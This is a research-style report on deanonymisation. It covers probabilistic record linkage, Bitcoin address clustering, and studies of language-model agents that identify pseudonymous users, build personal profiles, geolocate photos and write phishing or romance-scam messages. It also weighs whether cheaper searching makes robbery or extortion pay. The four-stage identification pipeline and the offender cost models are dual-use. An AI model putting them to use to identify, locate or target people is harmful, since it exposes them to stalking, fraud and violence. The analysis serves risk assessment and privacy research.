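Here $n$ is the number of people in the pool and $s_i$ is the number who share person $i$'s details, including person $i$. As the pool grows, more people share the same details. In one of the paper's examples, a method identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000, and the paper's model predicts that it would identify only 21% in a pool of 10,000. A good result in a small experiment may therefore be a poor guide to how well a method would work in a search of a whole country.

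### Deciding whether two records match

The calculations so far have assumed that the records contain no mistakes. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with mismatched records, in which two files list the same four people. Requiring identical first and last names linked only one of the four, because the files differed in capital letters, hyphens, nicknames and spellings such as "Steel" for "Steele". According to *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*, exact matching rarely links two different people but misses many true matches. Probabilistic matching copes better with errors and changes of address because it weighs all the evidence instead of requiring every field to agree.

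Most probabilistic matching follows a theory that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. For each field, such as surname, it uses two probabilities. The first, $m$, is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same person. It falls when the data contains errors or when people change their details. The second, $u$, is the chance that the field agrees when the records describe different people, which makes it a measure of coincidence. If the field agrees, its match weight is

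$\log_2(m/u),$

and if the field differs, the weight is $\log_2\big((1-m)/(1-u)\big)$, which is normally negative.

Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, gives figures for how often birth dates agree. Two records of the same person might agree 98% of the time. Records of two different people from a group whose ages span about 30 years would agree about once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement on the birth date therefore multiplies the odds of a match by 0.98/0.0001, or 9,800. The match weight is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, $\log_2(9{,}800)$, or about 13.3, so each extra point of weight doubles the odds.

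To decide on a pair of records, one adds the weights for all the fields to a starting weight, which reflects how unlikely it is that two records picked at random belong to the same person. Suppose that an analyst wants to link a list of 10,000 customers to a register of one million adults, and that every customer appears in the register once. A random pair then has a one-in-a-million chance of being a match, which gives a starting weight of −19.93. The weights for the fields, using some invented values, are:

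| Field | $m$ | $u$ | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.005 | +7.57 | −4.31 |
| Birth date | 0.98 | 0.0001 | +13.26 | −5.64 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | +0.99 | −5.64 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.001 | +9.64 | −2.32 |

If all four fields agree, their weights add up to 31.46, and the starting weight brings the total down to 11.53. A total weight $M$ corresponds to a match probability of $2^M/(1+2^M)$, which here is more than 99.9%. If the customer has moved, so that the postcode differs but the surname, birth date and sex still agree, the total is −0.43 and the probability is only a little over 40%.

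This calculation is closely related to counting bits. Singling out one person in a million takes about 20 bits, which is the deficit a pair of records starts with. When a field contains almost no errors, $m$ is close to 1 and the match weight is nearly equal to $-\log_2 u$, the number of bits the field provides. Errors in the data reduce the weight that each agreement adds.

Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds. The analyst links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends those in between to a person for review. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that once the analyst has fixed the acceptable rates of false links and missed links, no other rule sends fewer pairs to human review. Reviewing doubtful pairs by hand has therefore always been a large part of the work of linkage, and language models might now take it over.

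### How errors build up

Stale addresses cause two problems. They can make a true match hard to recognise, as the house move did in the example. Two old files may also agree on an address that the person has since left. The agreement raises the match weight and the link is correct, but whoever lives at that address now may have no connection to the person in the file. A high match probability means that two records probably describe the same person, even if both are out of date.

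Comparing every record in one file of 10,000 with every record in another of the same size takes 100 million comparisons, so analysts usually compare only records that share a feature, such as region. Sayers and colleagues note that this assumes there are no matches across groups. If someone moved to another region between the two records, those records will never be compared, however well the other details match.

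Records of different people can be falsely linked because they share a name. Agreement on a rare name is stronger evidence of a match than agreement on a common one. Sayers and colleagues illustrate this with two small files in which seven people have the surname Smith and three have the surname Sayers. Agreement on Sayers raises the odds of a match fivefold, while agreement on Smith raises them less than twofold. An analyst who gives every surname the same weight will be too confident that two records with the surname Smith belong to the same person.

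Relatives are even harder to tell apart. Two brothers who live together share a surname, a postcode and a sex, so if one of the files lacks birth dates, the other fields cannot distinguish them. The standard method also assumes that fields agree or differ independently, which often isn't true. Records that agree on the postcode will usually agree on the street too, so counting both at full weight exaggerates the evidence. Sayers and colleagues nevertheless cite a textbook that calls the resulting weights quite accurate, so the flaw may matter less for large statistical studies than for someone interested in one household.

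A false link does the most damage when later joins rely on it. Suppose an analyst wrongly links a customer named Anna Smith to another Anna Smith in the register, so the customer's profile now contains the other woman's address. When the analyst looks for relatives at that address, this second join may work perfectly and add the other woman's husband and children. The profile is now longer and more convincing, but most of it describes the wrong family.

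The risk of error grows with the number of joins. If each join is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a profile that depends on four joins has about an 81% chance ($0.95^4$) of being entirely correct. At 90% per join, the chance is 66%. An additional source can also expose a false link, for instance by showing that the customer is thirty years younger than the woman in the register, but this helps only if someone notices the conflict and rechecks the earlier join. Someone who buys a profile from a data broker usually can't do that, because the profile rarely shows which joins produced it.

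### Wealth on public ledgers

Public ledgers differ from the other sources because they reveal wealth before identity. Anyone can see the balance and past payments of an address (an account identifier), but not who owns it. One person can have many addresses, so the balance of one may be a small part of their holdings.

Analysts therefore try to group addresses that probably share an owner. The most common method for Bitcoin uses payments that draw on several addresses at once. Whoever makes such a payment normally controls all of those addresses, so the analyst puts them in one cluster. Möser and Narayanan (2021) explain in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* that this method misses any address that never pays jointly with another. Analysts can find some of the missing addresses by identifying change. Bitcoin users cannot spend part of a coin, so a payment usually has two outputs,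 one to the recipient and one that returns the surplus to the sender, often at a new address. An analyst who can tell which output is the change can add its address to the sender's cluster.

The ledger does not label the change, so analysts have to guess. Möser and Narayanan collected 35 million past transactions in which later activity had revealed the change, and used them to test 26 rules of thumb for identifying it. Most rules made few false identifications but applied to only a small share of transactions, typically finding between 10% and 30% of the change. A machine-learning model that combined the rules found about twice as much as a majority vote among them, with a similarly low false positive rate.

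Yet when Möser and Narayanan applied the model to the whole ledger, even a strict threshold let through enough false links to cause "cluster collapse", in which the clusters of separate owners merge into one. This is the problem of the two Anna Smiths on a much larger scale, since one false link joins everything on either side of it. They prevented most of the collapse by restricting which clusters could merge. Some users also create false links on purpose, combining several people's payments into one transaction to defeat the usual assumption that payments made together come from the same owner.

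A cluster of addresses reveals far more once someone links one of them to a real person, which researchers call tagging. Harrigan and Fretter (2016), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, describe combining clustering with tagging as an effective way to analyse Bitcoin activity, from single users to the whole system. If the clustering is right, one confirmed link between a name and an address exposes the balance and past payments of every address in the cluster. The person cannot undo this, because nobody can delete the ledger's history, and moving the money to new addresses creates another public record.

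Lynham and Goodell (2026), in *Privacy is Fungibility*, use an economic model of theft to show why visible holdings matter. It comes from an earlier paper by Kahn and colleagues on privacy and money. Suppose that one of $N$ people has something worth stealing. A thief gains $\varepsilon f$ from a successful theft, succeeds with probability $\alpha$ if the victim has the item, and pays a cost $c$ for each attempt. Nobody will rob people at random as long as

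$\frac{\alpha\varepsilon f}{N-1} < c,$

because most attempts would hit someone with nothing to take. If holdings and identities are both visible, the thief can go straight to the owner, and the division by $N-1$ disappears. With invented numbers, an expected gain of $50,000 from the right victim is worth only about $50 per attempt when the victim is one unknown person among a thousand.

Lynham and Goodell think thefts from individuals through attacks on the ledger itself are unlikely in practice, because such attacks are so difficult. Someone who forces the owner to make the transfer avoids that difficulty. For a violent crime, though, $c$ would be high, and visible balances do not reduce it.

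Ledgers are also incomplete because many people keep their cryptocurrency at an exchange, a company that holds it for them. The exchange typically pools its customers' funds in its own addresses, and the ledger does not show how much belongs to whom. *Cryptocurrency Network Analysis* (2025) explains that trades between customers do not appear on the ledger either, because the exchange records them privately. A rich customer's holdings may therefore be invisible on the ledger, while an address that seems to belong to a very rich person may be the exchange's. *Blockchain Data Analytics* (2025), a research review, reports that exchange addresses can also distort clustering on Ethereum, another large public ledger.

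A transfer can be just as hard to interpret. Someone who empties an address may have sold the coins, sent them to an exchange or moved them to another address of their own. The balance may also belong to a company, or moving it may require the approval of a second person who lives elsewhere. No blockchain contains a home address, so that has to come from another source, such as the customer file leaked from the cryptocurrency firm Ledger in 2020, which gives names and home addresses but not what each customer owns.

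## What does AI add to linking records and identifying people?

Automatic record linkage needs fields it can compare, such as surnames and birth dates. Much of what people reveal about themselves online is in ordinary sentences instead. Until recently, a person had to read those sentences to work out who had probably written them, but language models can now do that reading.

### What software could match before

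The best-known attack of the older kind used film ratings. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a few ratings were enough to match unnamed customers in a published Netflix dataset to reviewers on IMDb, a public film site. Their method scored candidates by the films they shared with the target and gave more weight to obscure films. In the version that Lermen and colleagues use for comparison, a film rated by $c$ people gets a weight of $1/\log(1+c)$, so a film with 50 raters counts about three times as much as one with 100,000.

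Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reran this attack with AI agents. They took a few ratings from each target's history, changed about half of them by one star, and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. They then asked the agents to find the matching record among 1,000. The table shows the share of targets the agents matched correctly.

| Ratings known | Older method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
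|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

With four or more ratings, the older method was almost as good as AI, so the main advantage of AI is that nobody has to design and tune the matching. With two ratings, GPT-5 did much better than the older method, while Claude 4.5 did slightly worse and its results varied a lot between samples.

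Search queries are harder for software to process than film ratings, which come as numbers and dates. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million queries from some 650,000 users, with pseudonyms in place of user names, and journalists identified one woman by reading hers. Ko and colleagues gave 40 of these search histories to an agent with web access, and it named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. That success rate can't be applied to all AOL users, because the researchers had picked histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or unusual interests.

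### Matching free text in four stages

Lermen and colleagues, whose paper appeared in February 2026, built a system that works directly on what people write. It has four stages:

1. Extract: a language model reads a user's posts and summarises what they reveal, such as the user's occupation, interests and city.
2. Search: software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and picks the candidates closest to the target.
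3. Reason: a language model compares the target with this shortlist and chooses the likeliest match, or none.
4. Calibrate: the system ranks its matches by confidence and drops those below a threshold. A stricter threshold raises precision and lowers recall.

The first stage removes the need for structured data. The third takes over the manual review of doubtful pairs.

Such a system is hard to test because researchers usually can't know who owns a truly anonymous account. Lermen and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They collected the profiles of users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and used a language model to remove names, links, usernames and other direct identifiers from the forum profiles. They also split individual Reddit users' posts into two sets and tested whether the system could match the sets.

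In their first experiment, they skipped the four stages and gave an agent with web search a summary of each of 338 Hacker News users. It correctly named 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise declined to guess, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each profile cost between $1 and $4. The agent did less well on Reddit, where it named 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people from a career forum. Many of the career posts discussed software jobs in general terms and contained little information about the writer.

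The four-stage system searched about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts for those belonging to the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. At 99% precision, it found 45.1% of them. An adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%, and the four-stage system without its reasoning stage found 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from having a model compare the shortlisted candidates.

The 45.1% recall is uncertain because, at 99% precision, the system can make only four or five mistakes in about 450 matches. A few more would force a stricter threshold and lower the recall. The paper's analysis of different pool sizes gives a recall of 33.0% for the same number of accounts at the same precision.

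The film-forum test was much harder. The system had to match 9,781 users' posts in Reddit's main film forum to their posts in five smaller ones, mainly using the films they reviewed. At 99% precision, it correctly matched 2.8% of the users, while the older method matched none. Almost half of the users had mentioned only one film in both the main forum and the smaller ones. At 90% precision, the system correctly matched 3.1% of users with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. In a third test, the researchers divided Reddit users' posts by date, leaving a gap of a year, and the system matched the earlier and later posts of about a third of the users at 99% precision. Together, the tests suggest that how much someone has written matters at least as much as the method.

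### Would it work on strangers?

Most people whom an offender might look for are in a pool far larger than 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a straight line to their LinkedIn results at 90% precision:

$\text{recall (\%)} \approx 98.35 - 8.88\,\log_{10} N$

where $N$ is the number of candidates. Each tenfold increase in the pool costs about nine percentage points. The line gives a recall of 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. These two figures are extrapolations, and the second is for a pool more than a thousand times larger than any they tested. Lermen and colleagues themselves call a similar projection from their Reddit data coarse.

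The test subjects had also linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were not trying to hide and probably revealed more in their posts than someone who was. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may inflate recall, but argue that it should not affect how often the system guesses wrongly, since a cautious system can decline to guess when it has little information.

A bigger problem is that every target in the main tests had a true match in the pool. An offender who starts with a forum account often cannot know whether its owner appears in the list he is searching. Let $\pi$ be the share of targets who do have a match, $T$ the share of these whom the system identifies correctly, and $W$ the share of these whom it links to the wrong person. Let $F$ be the share of targets without a match for whom it names somebody anyway. Then

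$\text{precision} = \dfrac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi W + (1-\pi)F}$

Lermen and colleagues estimated these rates on Reddit users, 5,000 of whom had no match. They report that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the system would identify at least 9% of the users who had a match, with 90% of its identifications correct.

The system may be good at declining to guess, but the test was too small to show that it is good enough for a search in which almost nobody has a match. With $T = 0.09$ and $\pi = 0.0001$, a precision of 90% requires $F$ to be no higher than about one in a million, which is too low to measure on 5,000 people. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a test of that size would produce no false matches about 60% of the time, yet precision in real use would be only about 8%.

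Even a correct match gives only a name, and perhaps an employer and a city, but not a home address.

### Tests with later models

The models in these experiments are no longer the best available. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat with newer ones. It tested 15 combinations of models and settings on 822 artificial interviews about work. Each interview used public facts about a real person who had posted under their own identity on Reddit. Human judges could not tell a sample of these interviews from real ones. The five best combinations each correctly named between 47% and 48% of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

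The models' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. For six of the combinations, between 18% and 45% of all the names they proposed were correct, compared with between 89% and 97% of the names they marked as high-confidence. An attacker could therefore discard most of the wrong names without checking them by hand.

Wen and Li describe a qualitative jump in AI models' ability to identify people within roughly a year. On 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 identified 42% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 identified 95% at its highest setting. This comparison exaggerates overall progress, because the older model was small and the researchers chose only interviews that at least one model had already solved.

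Identification rates are much lower on real interviews. Anthropic, an AI company, had published 1,250 anonymised interviews about how people use AI at work. Wen and Li found matches they considered verified for 43 of them (3.4%), although nobody could check these against the true names. Lermen and colleagues had earlier named 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection, also without firm confirmation. They had chosen scientists who discussed their past research, which an agent can compare with published papers, whereas most workers leave no such public record of their work.

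The newer results also show that the models are limited mainly by their searches. When the right name appeared in the search results, they picked it 91% of the time, but even the best combination brought up the name for only 53% of the interviews. Better reasoning would not help much with the rest unless it also led to better searches and there was a relevant page to find.

Cutting off a model's web access does not remove the risk entirely. Three open-weight models named between 15% and 28% of the people without searching, using only what they had learned in training. This probably affects people with a public reputation most, since training data contains little about someone who hardly appears online.

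### A large test in which almost every search failed

A much less successful attack involved records of Google searches, which EU law requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share with rival search engines in anonymised form. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to find the searches of 98,501 named people, most of whom they had found in the programmes of conferences and other events. They used AI to build profiles of these people from public sources and to look for matching searches.

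The team proposed matches for 1,972 people. Alphabet checked them and found that 93 were right and 1,118 were wrong, but it could not determine whether the other 761 were correct. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people targeted were correctly linked to any of their searches.

Alphabet both paid for the study and checked the matches. A company that has to hand its data to competitors does not obviously benefit from a low figure, but an independent check would have been better. The team also had no internet access inside the system that held the data and could not use private information about their targets, restrictions that a criminal might not face.

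The results probably differ from Lermen and colleagues' mainly because of the data. The forum users had often written hundreds of comments under one account. Alphabet had split the search histories into pieces of at most three records, and each combination of day, place, language and device had to cover at least 1,000 signed-in users. The AOL histories, by contrast, kept all of each person's searches together.

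Chatbot conversations show a similar contrast. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether a provider could link anonymised conversations to their authors. The method linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of users in a collection of programming sessions, but for only about 10% in a general collection. These results came with a false acceptance rate of 10%, which would produce too many wrong matches to manage in a large pool.

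d'Entremont and colleagues also measured what happens without human review. When people checked the AI's suggestions before submitting them, 11.3% of the matches were right. Without that check only 5.2% were right, but the process covered more people and found a larger share of them, 0.122% compared with 0.045%. For someone who needs any victim, the second approach might be better if wrong guesses cost little. A robber who has to visit each address would prefer the first, and even then most of his visits would be to the wrong person.

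### Inferring traits from text

A model can infer useful details about a person without naming them. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from short pieces of public writing. According to Thees and colleagues, who cite that study, the models were up to 85% accurate on the first guess, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators and 240 times as fast. Lermen and colleagues report that AutoProfiler, a later system with several cooperating agents, reached 85–92%.

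Removing names from a text does not prevent AI from identifying people. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that tools which delete names and places are not very effective against indirect clues, such as a landmark that reveals a city. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in their 143 interviews, and at least one model still identified the person in 85% of them.

*Profiling for Pennies* provides the newest measurements here. It tested a system that compiles a profile from a name and an employer. For 30 computer scientists, the most accurate version found about 96 facts each, 93% of them correct, for less than $3 a person. Human experts found about 15 facts, all of them correct. The experts took 18 minutes and the system 21, so it saved labour but wasn't faster. In a second test, 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds checked their own profiles and confirmed 92% of about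 68 facts.

At an error rate of 7%, each profile of 96 facts contains six or seven false statements. Another version using a different model found slightly more facts about the scientists, but about a fifth of them were wrong. Whether these errors matter depends on which facts are wrong. A mistaken home town might send a robber to the wrong part of the country, but he would have no use for a graduation date, even a correct one.

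In one case in the paper, the system used the places and times of a volunteer's social media posts to work out a weekly commute between two cities and the location of the family home. It also estimated the volunteer's wealth from how often they ate at expensive restaurants. The volunteer confirmed that this was accurate. The case is directly relevant to physical risk because one system estimated both whether someone was worth robbing and where they were likely to be, though a single case doesn't show how often such inferences succeed.

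### Photographs, faces and movements

People have long used buildings, plants or road signs to work out where a photograph was taken. Older software could do this only by comparing the photograph with a huge collection of labelled images, which general-purpose AI models do not need. *GeoShield* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model located 60% of users' photographs to street level. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that o3 was far more accurate than non-experts at locating privacy-sensitive images.

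More recent figures are lower. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), GPT-5 placed 20% of unaltered test photographs within 1 km of the correct location and 57% within 25 km. Claude Opus 4.5 placed 23% within 1 km and 50% within 25 km. These percentages fit a sample of only about 30 photographs, so one photograph would change them by about three points. The lower figures do not mean that the models got worse, because the earlier and later tests used different images and standards of success.

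Newer models probably locate photos more accurately, but in *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in how researchers compare them. In four of the five standard test collections they examined, most test images came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference data, so specialised software could identify the place by recognising a photographer's habits or camera. When they split one collection so that no photographer appeared in both the test and reference data, the leading specialised method's country accuracy fell from 73% to 47%. Two general-purpose models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol, then ranked first and second, so the older rankings had understated the risk from models that anyone can use.

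Knowing which neighbourhood a photograph was taken in still leaves many possible homes. In a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, a circle with a radius of 1 km would contain nearly 16,000 residents. The photograph narrows down the candidates considerably, but unless it shows something like a house number, picking one of them usually takes other information.

The evidence on faces is thinner. Software that compares a face with a collection of labelled photographs is older than today's language models. *Profiling for Pennies* tested an easier task, finding genuine photographs of a person whose name the system already had. Between 77% and 83% of the photographs that the three best versions found of the scientists were genuine and correctly matched, compared with 40% for the human experts. Among the volunteers, the figure was 60%. These results don't measure how well AI can name a stranger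 from a photograph taken in the street. Such a search would also return more wrong people as the collection of labelled photographs grew.

Movement data gives better results because it can lead straight to a home. In a study by Thees and colleagues, agents named 18 of 43 people from simulated location traces and gave the wrong name only once. They named nobody in 14 of the 16 cases that the researchers had judged impossible to resolve. In 2007, Krumm used hand-written rules and a telephone directory to identify drivers from their real GPS traces, and named only about 5% of 172.

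AI does not account for all of that improvement. Krumm's software often put the home at the wrong address, while Thees and colleagues generated their traces around true addresses. They also worked in Switzerland, where a national register shows how many homes a building contains.

### What an identification costs

Three of these studies give enough information to compare costs. The cost per correct result is the total cost divided by the number of successes, so it includes the cost of the failures.

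| Study | Task | Correct | Cost per person tried | Cost per correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Name a forum user | 226 of 338 | $1–4 | about $1.50–6 |
| Thees and colleagues | Name the person behind a location trace | 18 of 43 | $2.24 | about $5.35 |
| d'Entremont and colleagues | Find a named person's searches | 93 of 98,501 | about €0.10 | about €105 |

The first two rows include what the researchers paid to run the models but not the work of building the systems. The third includes the researchers' labour but not the cost of the models or Alphabet's checking. The tasks also differ too much for the table to show which method is best. The last row shows that trying a method on each person can cost very little while each correct result costs a lot.

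For comparison, d'Entremont and colleagues describe an earlier test in which human researchers tried to find 50 people in a British labour survey. They spent about three hours searching the web for each person, and longer on the most visible ones. They correctly matched 6 people using open information, and 12 after buying commercial data. Three hours of work costs about €105 per person at the wage d'Entremont and colleagues assume, whether or not the search succeeds.

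### What is new and what is only cheaper

AI's clearest new ability is matching free text to free text across a large pool without human help. A skilled investigator could probably have made many of the individual matches, but comparing 987 profiles with 89,000 accounts involves about 88 million pairs. No team could check that many by hand, and the older software found almost nothing. Working out where an ordinary photograph was taken, without training or a reference collection, is also new for most people, though not for experts.

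Otherwise, AI mostly makes existing methods cheaper or easier. Investigators could already guess a stranger's income from their posts, compile a profile from a name and an employer, or look up who lives at an address. Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack needed specialists in 2008, but an agent given plain-language instructions can now repeat it.

AI has helped less with confirming that a match is correct. A model's confidence estimate helps, but d'Entremont and colleagues learned how many of their matches were right only because Alphabet could look up the accounts. An offender can't do that and would have to watch the house or question a neighbour.

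## Would cheaper searching lead to more violence?

Watching a house or questioning a neighbour takes hours and may get an offender noticed, whereas an AI search for the same target costs a few dollars. How much a cheap search changes his plans depends on the time, money and risk that the rest of the crime involves.

### When an attack pays

Take an offender who wants money and attacks only if he expects to gain by it. For him, an attack pays when

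$q \cdot s \cdot L > F + A + P$

Here *L* is the amount he hopes to take, *q* is the chance that the victim has it, and *s* is the chance of extracting it from a victim who does. On the cost side, *F* is what he spends on finding the victim, and *A* is what he spends on the attack, including travel, weapons and accomplices. *P* is the expected penalty, meaning the chance of punishment multiplied by the sum he would pay to avoid it. Dividing both sides by *q·s* gives the smallest amount worth attacking for:

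$L_{\min} = \dfrac{F + A + P}{q \cdot s}$

The table applies this to invented figures. *A* + *P* is $50,000 for an attack in person and $50 for a threat sent by message. At first, *q·s* is 0.1 for the attack in person and 0.01 for the message, which most people would ignore. The last column is based on the assumption that halving an amount doubles the number of people who have at least that much.

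| Change | Smallest worthwhile amount | Growth in the number of worthwhile victims |
|---|---|---|
| In person: search cost falls from $2,000 to $5 | $520,000 → about $500,000 | 4% |
| In person: *q·s* then rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | about $500,000 → about $167,000 | threefold |
| By message: search cost falls from $2,000 to $5 | $205,000 → $5,500 | 37-fold |

Searching made up 4% of the total cost for the attack in person and 98% for the message, so free searching would lower each threshold by the same percentage. Tripling *q·s* cuts the threshold to a third, whatever the attack costs. Remote extortion therefore responds strongly to the cost of searching, while physical attack responds more to accuracy, as long as attacking costs far more than searching.

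### Searching a long list

The $2,000 in the table might be the price of a tip about one person. An offender without a tip has to work through a list of people, so *F* also includes what he spends on everyone he rejects.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 500 of the 100,000 people on a list are wealthy. An AI screen finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 450 wealthy people and 995 others, so *q* is 31% for anyone flagged. That is much higher than the 0.5% he would get by picking names at random, but more than two thirds of his visits would still be to the wrong person.

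He would have to research about 69 people for each one flagged, which would cost about $138,000 at $2,000 a person and $346 at $5. If *s* is one in three, *q·s* is again about 0.1, and the smallest worthwhile amount falls from $1.8 million at the higher price to $485,000 at the lower one. So cheap searching can matter a lot to a robber after all, because it lets him screen a crowd he could not have afforded to screen before. It matters most to robbers who have no informant, since someone with a reliable tip already has the information the screen would provide.

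To raise *q* to 90%, he would need to cut the wrong flags from 995 to about 50. A second AI search would do this only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, and a web page that wrongly describes someone as a rich investor could cause the same error in both. Watching the house would be a better check, but AI does not reduce the work involved.

### Herley's targeted attacker

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out much of the economics of choosing victims while trying to explain why most internet users escape harm despite poor security. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly rises with the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. At the minimum wage, that would pay for an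 hour's work on each of 386 targets.

In an experiment that Herley cites, 72% of people fell for targeted emails and 16% for generic ones. But this 4.5-fold improvement cannot make up for reaching almost a million times fewer people. An attacker who targets individuals therefore has to find victims worth far more than average, which is possible only if a few people hold much of the wealth and the attacker can identify them.

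Aggregated data can reveal wealth, and AI lowers the cost of researching each person. This does not make targeted attacks scalable in Herley's sense, because the total cost still grows in proportion to the number of people researched. At the $1 to $4 that Lermen and colleagues paid per profile, $2,800 would cover between 700 and 2,800 people. Florêncio and Herley (2011) observe in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but that finding the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than they are worth. That is probably still true, since a million profiles would cost $1 million to $4 million at those prices, but a profile that also contains an address and signs of wealth is worth more than a dog's name.

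Herley's later *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* classes attacks that require physical proximity to victims as non-scalable, because getting near a million people takes much more effort than getting near one.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, examines the mistakes attackers make in choosing targets. He calls a target viable if attacking them would yield a profit. Being rich is not enough, because the attacker also has to get the money out. As viable targets become rarer, the attacker has to limit himself to the surest prospects, and most viable targets escape. In one of his examples, when viable targets fall from one in 100,000 people to one in a million, the number of successful attacks falls about a thousandfold. Herley argues that scammers tell an absurd story about a Nigerian fortune for the same reason. It puts off everyone except the most gullible,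 so the scammers waste less time on people who would never pay.

The base rate matters here too. In another example from Herley, 90% of the people a set of clues picks out are viable targets when one person in 100 is viable, but less than 1% would be if only one in 100,000 were.

A very accurate way of picking targets might solve this problem for an attacker, but Herley points out that learning to recognise viable targets takes many examples, which the attacker cannot collect while such targets are so hard to find. AI weakens this obstacle for *q*, because a general-purpose language model can recognise signs of wealth without examples of past victims. The system in *Profiling for Pennies*, for instance, judged a volunteer's wealth from restaurant visits. AI helps much less with *s*, because public sources rarely show whether someone can move their money without a second person's approval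 or would give in to threats.

### Cheap mistakes and expensive ones

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply this economics to language models. Like Brundage and colleagues, they expect AI to make careful attacks on many people practical. They do not think the models' errors matter much, because if 10% of attempts fail when a model makes something up, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. That is reasonable for an attack on a computer, where the attacker loses almost nothing by failing, but a robber who goes to the wrong house has still spent all of *A* and taken the full risk of arrest.

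Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI can automate phishing in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*. They sent 101 volunteers either generic scam emails or personalized ones written by experts, by AI, or by AI with a person checking. About 12% clicked the link in the generic emails, compared with 54% for emails written by experts and 54% for those written by AI alone. The experts needed 30 minutes per email, including research on the recipient, while the automated system needed one minute of human time.

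Heiding and colleagues then estimated that if 2.35% of clicks brought in $136 each, a phisher who could otherwise earn the world's average wage would make about $1 an hour more than that wage with expert emails and $98 more with AI. After paying about $16,000 to build the AI system, he would break even at roughly 9,900 targets. These estimates are probably too high, because they leave out the work of turning a click into money and take the 2.35% from ordinary marketing. The comparison between methods is more reliable. Human checking raised the click rate slightly, to 56%, but took more than three extra minutes per email, so skipping it was more profitable. Checking would be worth the extra time to a robber with $50,000 at stake in each attack.

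AI can lower the cost of the attack itself when the attack consists of talking. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-baiting operations, which win a victim's trust over weeks and then push a fake investment. Workers screen each contact for money (roughly *q*) and susceptibility to manipulation (roughly *s*). In one compound, 87% of the staff did nothing but find contacts and chat with them, and many of these workers were victims of trafficking. Gressel and colleagues also had 22 people chat for a week with an AI agent and a human operator, without telling them that one was a machine. Participants complied with 46% of the agent's requests and 18% of the human's. The sample is small and the study concerns fraud rather than extortion, but the result suggests that AI can improve *A* and *s* for the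 attacker, as well as *F*, when everything happens by message.

*Ransomware* is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model runs the whole attack for about $0.70, and argues that such automation would make it worthwhile to extort smaller victims whom gangs used to ignore. The last row of the table shows this effect as a fall in the smallest worthwhile amount. No comparable evidence exists for attacks in person, where most of the cost comes from what the attacker does away from a computer.

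### When someone else takes the risk

In the cost model, the same person chooses the victim and carries out the attack. But Acquisti and Tucker (2022), in *Guns, Privacy, and Crime*, note that professional criminals sometimes recruit less skilled ones and direct them to targets. Suppose an organiser in another country pays a crew $5,000 and has little chance of being arrested. His *A* + *P* would be about $5,000 instead of $50,000. With *q·s* at 0.1, the same fall in search costs would lower his threshold from $70,000 to about $50,000. That is a drop of more than a quarter, compared with 4% when *A* + *P* is $50,000.

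Accuracy may also matter less to the organiser. If he pays the crew only when they succeed, he loses almost nothing when an address is wrong and has little reason to check it. The crew risks arrest, and the people who live at that address suffer the violence. For the organiser, hiring a crew therefore makes physical attack more like remote extortion. This is probably the most serious objection to the idea that cheap searching barely affects violence.

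### When offenders misjudge the odds

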